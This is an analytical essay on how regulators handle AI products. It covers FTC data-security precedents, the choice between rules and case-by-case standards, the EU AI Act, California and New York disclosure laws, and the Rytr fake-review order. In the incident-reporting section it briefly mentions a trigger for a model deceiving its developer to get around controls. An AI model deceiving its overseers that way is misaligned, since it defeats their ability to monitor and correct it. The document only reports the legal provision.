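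The case against Wyndham was clear on the facts the FTC alleged. The FTC said the company had no firewalls at all at critical points in its network and never required some users to change a default password. After the second break-in, the company must have known that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 advising against many of the same practices, and an earlier complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, matched the Wyndham allegations on five points. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed, however. The court took the allegations as true without deciding whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and the company settled later that year.

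An AI company could therefore face a claim over unreasonable safeguards even though no rule defines what counts as unreasonable. If it gave an agent working passwords and an open internet connection with no monitoring, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected liability. A company whose monitoring failed would have a better argument, at least the first time. After that, its own incident would count as a warning, and so to some extent would published guidance or a complaint against a competitor. Companies have the least warning of liability for the first failure of a new kind, but a regulator looking for a test case may find that sort of dispute most attractive.

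The end of Chevron deference in 2024 may have weakened this objection. If courts now always decide for themselves what Section 5 means, there is little reason to demand "ascertainable certainty" about the FTC's reading of it. Courts have also applied that stricter test to agencies' interpretations of their own regulations, so a company accused of breaking a vague AI rule might be entitled to more notice than one accused under the much vaguer statute.

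### Why an order to be "reasonable" can fail

LabMD tested cancer samples for doctors. Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. She shared her documents folder, which exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. A security firm called Tiversa found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file had spread across file-sharing networks. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

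The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013. Its in-house judge dismissed the case because the agency had not shown that consumers had suffered substantial injury or were likely to. The commissioners reversed him in 2016 and ordered the company, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

In 2018 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia vacated the order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's lax security had been unfair, so it did not contradict *Wyndham*. The law firm Orrick complained in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018) that the court had passed up a chance to clarify the law and had instead decided the case on vagueness, which took up only six pages of the combined briefs. The order did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular and gave no usable measure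 of what "reasonable" meant.

Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's programme is unreasonable because it lacks some measure, x. LabMD calls an expert who says x is unnecessary, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who says the opposite. The judge cannot tell from the order who is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge orders x anyway, the agency can return later to ask for y and z, until the court is more or less running the company. The penalty could be up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day a violation continued, and the appeals court thought that enforcing such an imprecise order might deny due process.

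The FTC had used similar wording before LabMD. Google accepted a "reasonably designed" privacy programme in 2011, and the phone maker HTC agreed in 2013 to safeguards "appropriate to" its size and complexity. This is good evidence that settlements are untested bargains, because company after company had signed similar terms before LabMD persuaded an appeals court to reject them. Boshell warned in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the ruling put the FTC's existing consent orders in doubt. The episode also shows that an agency can correct course between cases, since the FTC said in 2020 that it had made its data-security orders more specific, partly because of *LabMD*.

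*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are fairly easy to reconcile. "Reasonable" can be clear enough as a standard for suing a company but too vague for an order that carries daily penalties. An order that required only "reasonable AI safeguards" would probably be unenforceable in the three states covered by *LabMD* and open to challenge elsewhere. Experts may well disagree more about AI safeguards than about passwords, so the hearing Tjoflat imagined would be even harder to resolve. He suggested that the FTC might have obtained an enforceable order if it had complained only about LimeWire and told LabMD to prevent staff from installing unauthorised programs. A similar order for AI might forbid a company to test agents on machines that can reach the public internet.

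The court also said that harm to consumers is not enough to make a practice unfair. The FTC must also point to a well-established standard in a statute, the Constitution or the common law, a condition that could matter more for new AI duties. In LabMD's case, the court found that standard in negligence. Ambro, by contrast, quoted the FTC's 1980 policy statement that unjustified injury can be sufficient by itself. A complaint about careless testing of an AI agent could probably rest on negligence under either approach. A complaint that an algorithm does more harm than good, without alleging carelessness, would be much harder to bring under Tjoflat's approach.

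Precision also has drawbacks in a field that changes this fast. More than half of the privacy settlements that Solove and Hartzog studied had terms lasting twenty years. A ban on testing agents with internet access would be clear enough to enforce today, but it could become pointless or crippling long before it expired in 2046, and the company would have to ask the FTC to change it. Other companies would also learn less from it than from a general duty of care, unless their testing worked the same way.

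## The case for writing rules first, and how AI rules have fared

A rule can be as precise as the court in *LabMD* wanted and still apply to every company from the same date. Companies learn what they must do before anyone accuses them, and people other than the defendant have a say in the rule. *The Case for "Unfair Methods of Competition" Rulemaking* (Chopra and Khan, 2020) is the best-known recent statement of this view. Rohit Chopra was an FTC commissioner at the time, and Khan had worked in his office before she became chair. They argued that US competition law had developed entirely through cases, which had made it unpredictable, expensive to enforce and closed to most of the people it affected. They wanted the FTC to write rules as well as bring cases.

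Chopra (2018), in *Comment of Federal Trade Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, had already set out much of the argument, with Khan's help. In competition cases, judges often apply the "rule of reason", weighing all of a practice's effects on a market. A business has to work out whether a practice is legal from rulings by dozens of courts, each based on the facts of its own case. Chopra thought this favoured large companies. A start-up that cannot estimate its legal risk will probably avoid the practice, while an established rival can afford to try it and defend it in court. The case could easily last ten years, with some expert economists charging more than $1,300 an hour. Anyone else with a stake in the outcome could do little more than file an amicus brief, a written argument from a non-party.

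Chopra also read the FTC's origins differently from people who prefer cases. The Senate committee of 1914 had declined to list unfair practices, but he stressed that Congress created the agency partly because court rulings on competition were slow and inconsistent. He also stressed that Congress expected the FTC to set standards for whole markets. One of Khan's fellow commissioners disputed this in a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, noting that the House had rejected a power to make binding rules and the Senate had never proposed one. Both could be right, since Congress may have wanted clearer standards without letting the agency write them as rules.

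These complaints were about competition law, but the one about participation applies to AI almost unchanged, because outsiders have no part in negotiating a consent order. The complaint about ambiguity applies in part. "Reasonable" safeguards for an AI agent are probably as hard to define as reasonable competition, though nobody needs a new rule to know that inventing earnings figures is illegal. The complaint about cost is weaker, since most of the FTC's consumer cases settle, and expert witnesses become a serious expense only when a company contests the case.

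The legal route that Chopra and Khan proposed is little help with most AI products. They wanted the FTC to define unfair methods of competition through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, using a clause in the 1914 Act that lets it make "rules and regulations". Complaints about AI products mostly concern unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and Congress imposed a slower procedure for rules on such practices in 1975.

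### When a rule is worth writing

The legal economist Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that whether a rule is worth the effort of writing depends largely on how often people will use it. In his terms, a rule is a law whose content is settled before people act, and a standard is a law whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write because the drafters have to do research that a court would otherwise do later. But it makes each dispute easier to decide, because the judge only has to find out what happened.

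Suppose a rule on AI agents costs $5 million more to write than a general duty of care, and saves $50,000 in each later dispute. It breaks even after 100 disputes. If changes in the technology make the rule useless after 40 disputes, it has saved only $2 million, a net loss of $3 million.

A clear rule also saves money outside court. Companies pay lawyers to tell them what the law requires, and a clear rule makes that advice cheaper even for a company that is never sued. If 1,000 companies each save $4,000 on advice, that covers $4 million of the rule's cost, and the savings from only 20 disputes would cover the rest. The rule would then be worth writing even if it lasted for only 40 disputes.

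Once a court has explained in a test case what a vague duty requires, later disputes about it cost less to resolve, so a rule saves less. If a few good precedents cut the rule's saving from $50,000 to $10,000 a dispute, and we ignore the cost of advice, the same rule needs 500 disputes to pay for itself. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours test cases where courts produce clear precedents early, which the FTC's settlements rarely do.

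AI products have huge numbers of users, which favours rules, but they change within months, which favours cases. One compromise is to write rules about things that change slowly, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, and leave technical safeguards to a general duty. Kaplow also separated the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be complicated and a standard can be simple, so the common complaint that rules are too crude for AI applies to simple rules. A complicated rule would fit better, but it would take more work to write and might not last any longer.

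Kaplow's sums leave out whether the threat of a case makes a company careful in the first place. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety requirements imposed beforehand. He identified four factors that decide which works better:

- whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
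- whether the people it harms would actually sue
- what each system costs to run

Liability usually has two advantages over regulation: it leaves safety decisions to companies, which know their own products better than regulators do, and it costs less to run because courts act only when something goes wrong. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed a company's assets or when the company would probably avoid being sued.

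A company with assets of $100 million might have a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But the company can't lose more than its $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $500,000. Even if buying the safeguard protected it from all liability, it would be spending $5 million to save $1 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company no financial reason to buy the safeguard, but a regulator can require it.

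Avoiding lawsuits has a similar effect. If victims bring only one claim in ten, a company that does $1 million of harm can expect to pay about $100,000. People may well not sue over an AI product if the harm to each of them is small or they can't trace it to one company. The largest developers have enough assets to pay for almost any ordinary accident, but a small company, or a volunteer who releases a model for anyone to download, does not. No company could pay for the worst outcomes that people fear from advanced AI.

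This only partly applies to the FTC, which can sue without waiting for a victim and rarely gets a fine for a first violation. The knowledge factor also weighs against detailed regulation of AI, because developers understand their models far better than any agency does. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), assumes both a poorly informed regulator and companies that may not pay for all the harm they do, and finds that using regulation and liability together is generally best. That seems a sensible starting point for AI, and it strengthens the case for rules that make companies disclose what they know.

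### What happened when the FTC wrote rules

The slower procedure comes from the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which Congress passed after the FTC issued a burst of consumer rules. The agency must first publish an advance notice describing the problem and asking for comments. It then publishes a draft rule with its reasons to believe the practice is widespread. If the economic effect is large, it must also analyse the costs and benefits. Anyone interested can ask to speak at an informal hearing, and can sometimes cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. If someone challenges the final rule, the FTC must show a court that substantial evidence supports it.

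The main benefit of rulemaking is that the FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks a rule, even for a first violation. Under Khan, the agency used its rulemaking powers more than it had in decades. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2024)* describes most of the rules in the table below, several of which have since failed.

| Subject of the rule | Started | Final text | Result |
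|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a business or government | December 2021 | March 2024 | In force |
| Fake reviews and testimonials | November 2022 | August 2024 | In force |
| Hidden fees | November 2022 | January 2025 | In force for event tickets and short-term lodging |
| Car dealers | July 2022 | January 2024 | An appeals court vacated it in January 2025 |
| Subscriptions | October 2019 | November 2024 | An appeals court vacated it in July 2025; the FTC has started again |
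| Non-compete clauses in job contracts | January 2023 | May 2024 | A trial judge set it aside in August 2024; the FTC gave up its appeal in September 2025 |
| Commercial surveillance | August 2022 | None | Still only "potential" in September 2025 |

Three of the six finished rules survived, and each of those took about two years. The procedure is slow, but it is workable for regulating a narrow and plainly dishonest practice.

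Two of the other rules failed because the FTC had skipped a step in making them. It had not published an advance notice for the car-dealer rule, which it estimated would have saved buyers 72 million hours a year. For the subscription rule, it had left out a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. Settlements hardly ever fail like this, because the company that might object has already agreed to the terms. Restarting the subscription rule has at least let the FTC ask broader questions. JD Supra's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that the agency is now asking about payment processors and other intermediaries, which the old rule did not specifically address.

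The non-compete rule came closest to testing Chopra and Khan's own proposal, because the FTC made it under the 1914 clause. The public took part, submitting more than 21,000 comments, including some from nurses, fast-food workers and hairdressers. But a Texas judge held that the agency had no power to make the rule. The FTC gave up on it in September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. That same week, the agency brought a case against one employer, Gateway Services, over non-compete clauses. An agenda that the FTC (2026) prepared for publication in August includes removing the rule from the federal code.

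The proposal closest to AI drew much less participation. The FTC had described impersonation as a kind of fraud that generative AI could "turbocharge". In 2024 it proposed extending its impersonation rule to anyone who supplies a product or service knowing, or having reason to know, that someone will use it for unlawful impersonation. The extension might have covered some makers of voice-cloning software. The FTC received 85 comments, which staff were still reviewing late that year.

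The surveillance rule would have mattered most to AI companies. In its opening notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the FTC asked 95 questions about how companies collect and use personal data, including questions about wrong or discriminatory automated decisions. Within days, Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein (2022), in *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, predicted that such a broad notice was unlikely to produce a rule any time soon. They were right, and three years later an FTC agenda still listed the rule as "potential". Coyer (2026), in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*, reported in February that the agency planned to avoid AI regulations.

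The FTC is still pursuing some rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Consumer Protection Update* (2026), it began work on rental-housing fees in March 2026 and on grocery and food-delivery prices in April. It first proposed a fee rule for the whole economy, then finished one for two industries, and is now considering others one at a time. This resembles the gradual approach that supporters of test cases recommend, but it includes public comment.

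A finished rule can also outlast guidance on the same subject. In 2021, over two commissioners' dissents, the FTC issued a policy statement on when health apps must tell people about data breaches. It put similar duties into a rule in 2024. Under new leadership, the agency later withdrew the statement but left the rule in place. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) says the statement had "provided minimal benefit" and that the rule had superseded it.

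### The EU AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in writing rules first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The draft classified AI systems by use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, so legislators added them during negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

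Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect first, in February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new deadlines of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The Act's transparency rules, which require providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, were in effect by late August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

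The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Since 2 August 2025 developers have had to document new models, and for the most powerful ones they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could not issue fines under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some testing may fall outside these powers because of an exemption for research.

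Chopra complained that a competition case could take ten years. The AI Act took more than five to get from a proposal to enforceable duties for the most powerful models, and will have taken more than six and a half for hiring and credit. Those years brought a public debate that no settlement would have had, but the final text still leaves a good deal undefined. Developers of the most powerful models must provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which is no clearer than the "reasonably designed" programme that the court rejected in *LabMD*. A voluntary code of practice supplies some of the detail for companies that sign it. The Commission's first decisions against particular companies will probably settle much of the rest, as test cases do in the US.

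### How three American states dropped a duty of care

Lawmakers in California, New York and Colorado each passed a bill that would have imposed a broad duty on AI companies to prevent harm. None of those duties is in force, and the laws that replaced them rely mostly on disclosure.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and generally to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Each company writes its own framework, so it largely chooses the standard that the state can penalise it for failing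 to meet. The FTC has long enforced privacy policies in a similar way.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the ban. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours.

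Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Lawmakers moved its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, due on 1 January 2027, that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. Any company that spent 2025 preparing for the original Act prepared for duties that never applied. In Kaplow's terms, the state did the work of writing a rule, but politics rather than technology made it obsolete before its first dispute.

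The surviving state laws may not last either, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. How careful an AI developer must be is again largely up to judges applying ordinary negligence law. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

### Reporting rules that miss incidents

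Disclosure rules still have to define what companies must disclose. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the definitions in the AI Act and SB 53. They also designed their own reporting scheme and tried it on ten AI incidents, from a state-sponsored hacking campaign to psychological harm from chatbots. The scheme worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. It worked less well for harm that builds up slowly across many users, and it caught some of those incidents only because it allowed related events to count as one.

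SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together. One of its thresholds requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or property damage above $1 billion. A company can apply those figures easily, but as Gomez and colleagues point out, a hack that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical incident only if it leads to actual harm such as death or injury, and by then it may be too late to do much about it. The only trigger Gomez and colleagues found that needs no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

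The AI Act has the opposite fault. It defines serious incidents partly as "serious harm to a person's health" and as breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer has no obvious way to tell from its own usage data when either has happened. Somebody will have to decide what counts, either in guidance or in the first case against a company that failed to report.

The EU's rules on computer failures in finance show that a workable definition is possible. Their thresholds include disruption to more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. But financial regulators had decades of experience to draw on, and banks had long sorted their losses into agreed categories. AI companies don't yet describe the same harms in the same terms. The early AI reporting rules may prove most useful for the records they produce, which could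 help rule-makers choose better thresholds later.

### A rule that grew out of lawsuits

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. It followed lawsuits by families who blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides. A mother who had sued the company Character.AI campaigned for the bill. Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

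The lawsuits gave lawmakers facts, but when the bill passed, no court had reached a final judgment on what a chatbot company owes its users. Mills reports that five of the wrongful-death suits settled in January 2026, so those cases will not produce one. California needed only a few complaints to write its rule, whereas supporters of test cases usually imagine a regulator collecting decisions until it knows what a rule should require. A few complaints were probably enough because the harm was easy to describe and some of the precautions were cheap and obvious. It would be much harder to write a rule on the security of AI agents this way.

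SB 243 will also produce court cases, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages without waiting for a regulator. Courts will then have to decide when a reasonable person would mistake a chatbot for a human. In August 2026 a state Assembly committee cleared SB 300, a follow-up bill that included measures against manipulative design and the fostering of emotional dependence. Those measures would be far harder to apply than a reminder every three hours, and courts would need several cases to work out what counts as dependence.

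## The case for enforcing only settled law

Supporters of test cases argue that nobody knows enough about AI yet to write good rules for it. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, saw the same ignorance as "a reason to stay our hand". Then in the minority at the FTC, he wrote that neither AI's critics nor its enthusiasts really understood its potential. He argued that the agency should punish people who use AI to lie, cheat or steal exactly as it would if they had used any other tool. But Congress had not given it the power to regulate AI, he wrote, and it should not "bend the law to get at AI".

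A regulator who enforces only settled law can still bring many cases. Ferguson supported the one against DoNotPay because exaggerating what a product can do is an ordinary kind of deception, but he objected to using a case to create a new duty. Holyoak (2024), a fellow Republican, added in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would very probably reject. Other companies follow settlements closely and may change what they do for fear of being next. Solove and Hartzog had described this as how consent orders come to work like common law. Holyoak saw danger in it, because an untested theory can spread through an industry before any judge has examined it.

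Both commissioners were dissenting from the case against Rytr, the one part of Operation AI Comply they opposed.

### What the FTC alleged against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 tools for emails, blog posts, story plots and the like. A subscription cost $9 a month for limited text or $29 for unlimited text. From April 2021, one tool wrote testimonials and reviews. The user chose a language and a tone, typed a few words, and received up to three versions to copy.

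The FTC's *Complaint* gives several examples. One user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool produced a review in which a delighted owner said their dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. None of those details came from the user, so anyone who posted the review would almost certainly be posting something false. Some customers had generated far more reviews than they could honestly have needed. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each produced more than 10,000. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

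The FTC made two claims under Section 5. The first was that Rytr had supplied its customers with the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold shops clothing falsely labelled as wool. The shopkeepers knew the truth but their customers did not, and the Court held the clothing company responsible. The second claim was that the review tool was unfair, because it had little or no legitimate use and would probably fill the market with fake reviews.

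According to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*, the FTC had issued its rule banning businesses from buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, about five weeks before it charged Rytr. The Rytr case targeted the company that made the tool rather than a business that bought reviews.

Rytr, which had already withdrawn the tool, settled without admitting or denying anything. Under the terms in the Federal Register notice (2024), Rytr could not sell any service dedicated to generating reviews, and it had to keep records and report on its compliance. The order would last 20 years, a term that *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from the software trade group SIIA, called onerous. The Commission made the order final on 16 December 2024, over the same two dissents.

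### Why two commissioners dissented

Ferguson objected mainly that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deception. People can also write a false review with a pencil or a word processor, and nobody thinks the makers of those tools have broken the law. He compared the case to two Supreme Court rulings on copyright. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people copied on its Betamax video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that the makers of file-sharing software could be liable, because they had distributed it to promote illegal copying.

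The FTC had recently accepted a similar limit. Its first draft of the impersonation rule would have covered anyone who supplied the means to impersonate, and it added the knowledge condition in its 2024 proposal only after commenters objected. Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if Rytr's tool had no legitimate use.

Holyoak concentrated on the unfairness claim. The tool produced drafts, and the FTC had not identified any that anyone had posted. She thought even a wrong draft could help an honest reviewer. A dog owner who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that it made the shedding worse, and write that instead. This is plausible for one dog owner, but much less so for the subscriber with 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services.

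### How the Commission set the order aside

By December 2025, Ferguson chaired the FTC and Holyoak had left. Only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, had told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December, Ferguson and Mark Meador cancelled the Rytr order. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this the FTC's first action to carry out the plan.

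The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador relied on the public interest. Their argument depended on the premise that the complaint had described no violation. They reasoned that an order correcting no violation could not benefit anyone, and that an order with no benefit was an undue burden on innovation.

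They identified at least three situations in which the FTC and the courts had accepted a means-and-instrumentalities claim, and found that Rytr fitted none of them.

| Situation | Earlier example | Why Rytr fell outside it, according to the two commissioners |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Misleading list prices that shops repeated to customers | Rytr created no such material itself, and the FTC alleged no false review that anyone had used |
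| The product is inherently deceptive | Punch boards made for illegal lotteries | A customer could use the tool for an honest first draft |
| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5 | A clockmaker that knew a licensee was using its trademark to mislead buyers | The FTC alleged heavy use, but not that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone published the reviews |

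The second row relies on a generous reading of the complaint. Ferguson and Meador wrote that the complaint acknowledged the tool's value for writing an editable first draft. The paragraph they cited says only that the tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, and it doesn't mention drafts or editing.

The commissioners found that the unfairness claim failed two of the three parts of the Section 5 test. They said the FTC had not given enough facts to show that substantial injury was even likely. In weighing harm against benefit, they counted saving people time as a benefit and reasoned that consumers generally gain from new tools, even though almost all of them also have illegal uses. They did not discuss whether consumers could reasonably avoid the injury. The FTC's case was probably strongest on that part, since shoppers can rarely recognise a well-written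 fake.

### Whether the law was settled

Two consumer groups had defended the order when the FTC asked for comments in 2024. Consumer Reports (2024) pointed out that the statute covers injury that is "likely", so the FTC did not need to find a victim. Rytr invented details its customers had not supplied, which made deceptive reviews the normal result. Consumer Reports also answered the comparison with pencils. It asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant and got them, but still considered ChatGPT a harder case than Rytr, because a general chatbot has many other uses and preventing every abuse of it would be far more burdensome than limiting one review tool.

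Rytr sold all 43 tools in a single subscription, so a customer might have paid for help with emails and never opened the review tool. Truth in Advertising (2024) therefore went too far in arguing that people bought the review tool to fabricate reviews. It reasoned that an honest customer has no financial reason to pay for help with a review.

It is harder to judge whether Rytr knew, or had reason to know, what its customers were doing. One subscriber had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. Consumer Reports thought Rytr had almost certainly anticipated what such customers were doing. But the FTC had not alleged that anyone at Rytr looked at these records, or that the reviews ever appeared online. The agency had the text of some reviews and could presumably have searched review sites for matches. A few published examples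 would have answered much of the dissenters' case on injury without any new legal theory, so the reversal may have resulted as much from a lack of evidence in the complaint as from a mistaken view of the law.

The best precedent for the FTC's side is *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), which concerned Qchex, a website that created and delivered cheques for its users without verifying them. Fraudsters abused it heavily over six years, and the appeals court held the company liable for an unfair practice. The same court repeated in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* that a company can commit an unfair practice by helping someone else's scheme if the injury was predictable, even if the company did not know of the harm. Ferguson and Meador did not discuss *Neovi*.

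The Qchex case does not settle the matter, though, because Qchex's cheques had cost people money, whereas the FTC never showed that a Rytr review had misled anyone. The court also stressed that Qchex did harm "through its own deeds" by making and delivering the cheques, while Rytr's customers had to copy and post the reviews themselves. *FTC Busts Check-Issuing Website for Unfair Practices* (2010), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, doubted that this separates a company's conduct from its users'. The law on a tool with some honest uses was therefore less settled than either side claimed. This is a general difficulty for the view that the FTC should enforce only settled law, because people who hold it can disagree about what is settled.

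### The cost of waiting for injury

Holyoak wrote that unfairness "requires proof—not speculation—of harm". Read strictly, this standard would stop the FTC from acting until somebody had been hurt. For fake reviews the delay might do little harm, because the agency could find one, sue, and prevent the rest. It would do much more harm with a product whose first serious failure might also be its worst. Consumer Reports was worried about slower damage. It said that regulators had held back while the web and social media grew, and that decades later they were struggling to add privacy protections.

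An agency that enforces only settled law can still act before anyone is injured. Ferguson and Meador accepted that likely injury is enough, but objected that the FTC had given no facts to show injury was likely. An agency could show this with test results, or with what happened with a similar product. That still leaves out cases where the evidence is thin and the possible harm is very large, which Ferguson would presumably want Congress to address.

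The commissioners did not apply the same standard of proof to their own claim that the order was holding back AI. They did not name any product that a company had abandoned because of the order, and Rytr could still sell its other tools.

### A reversal without a court ruling

No court ruled on either theory. Lawyers had been curious to see how a similar complaint would fare in litigation, according to the article *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, but they did not find out from the Rytr case. Rytr consented to the order in 2024 and to its removal in 2025, so nobody had a reason to appeal either time. The Commission's membership had changed between the two decisions. Setting aside the order was unusual because the FTC has reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years and has nearly always modified them instead, according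 to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025).

One reply is that no court had approved the original order either. An agency that comes to think an untested settlement was wrong has little reason to enforce it for another 19 years. That is a good argument for releasing Rytr, but the release gives other companies nothing lasting to rely on, because a future Commission could bring the same claim against a different tool. A contested case might have produced a ruling, but it would have cost both sides much more.

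The commissioners distrusted norms made by settlement, but cancelling this settlement in effect created a norm too. Hogan Lovells took the reversal to mean that tools with both lawful and unlawful uses are not inherently unlawful, and expected that states might bring more cases instead.

### The 2026 policy statement

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter sent in March, warned that there was no decided law to explain. The FTC's website listed 13 consumer-protection cases involving AI, and none appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits. The letter also quoted Ferguson's own 2024 objection to agencies announcing "de facto rules" through supposedly non-binding policy statements.

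The FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July. Ferguson and Meador, still the only commissioners, approved the proposal 2–0. The FTC's theory is that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that steers its system's answers towards undisclosed ideological aims may be deceiving them. Complying with a state law would not excuse the company. The FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as an example and argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the rules at issue.

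Some of the FTC's proposed policy statement is compatible with enforcing only settled law. A company that promised neutral answers and secretly slanted them would be deceiving its customers in a familiar way. According to Spencer Fane (2026), the proposal does not cover ordinary mistakes or the blocking of illegal content. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance. The FTC also asked for comments, as TechFreedom had urged.

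But earlier FTC cases on AI were about false claims, as Free Press (2026) pointed out, while the proposal infers a promise of accuracy from the way companies market AI in general. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* calls this a "significant new theory" that extends to how companies design their models. Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), complained that the FTC had not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer. Ferguson had made much the same criticism of the Rytr complaint. He had also warned that the Rytr theory endangered free speech, and EFF (2026) now argued that his own proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. In 2004 an earlier FTC chairman refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he did not think a government agency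 should evaluate the news.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputed the FTC's premise that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with what Ferguson wrote in 2024. Others who share his general outlook have been more consistent. The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agreed with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws would be harmful, but insisted that Section 5 is "not a blank check" for policing what AI systems say. The principle can survive a chairman who departs from it, but it does little to restrain an agency if the agency's own leaders decide which law is settled and no court reviews them.

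The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

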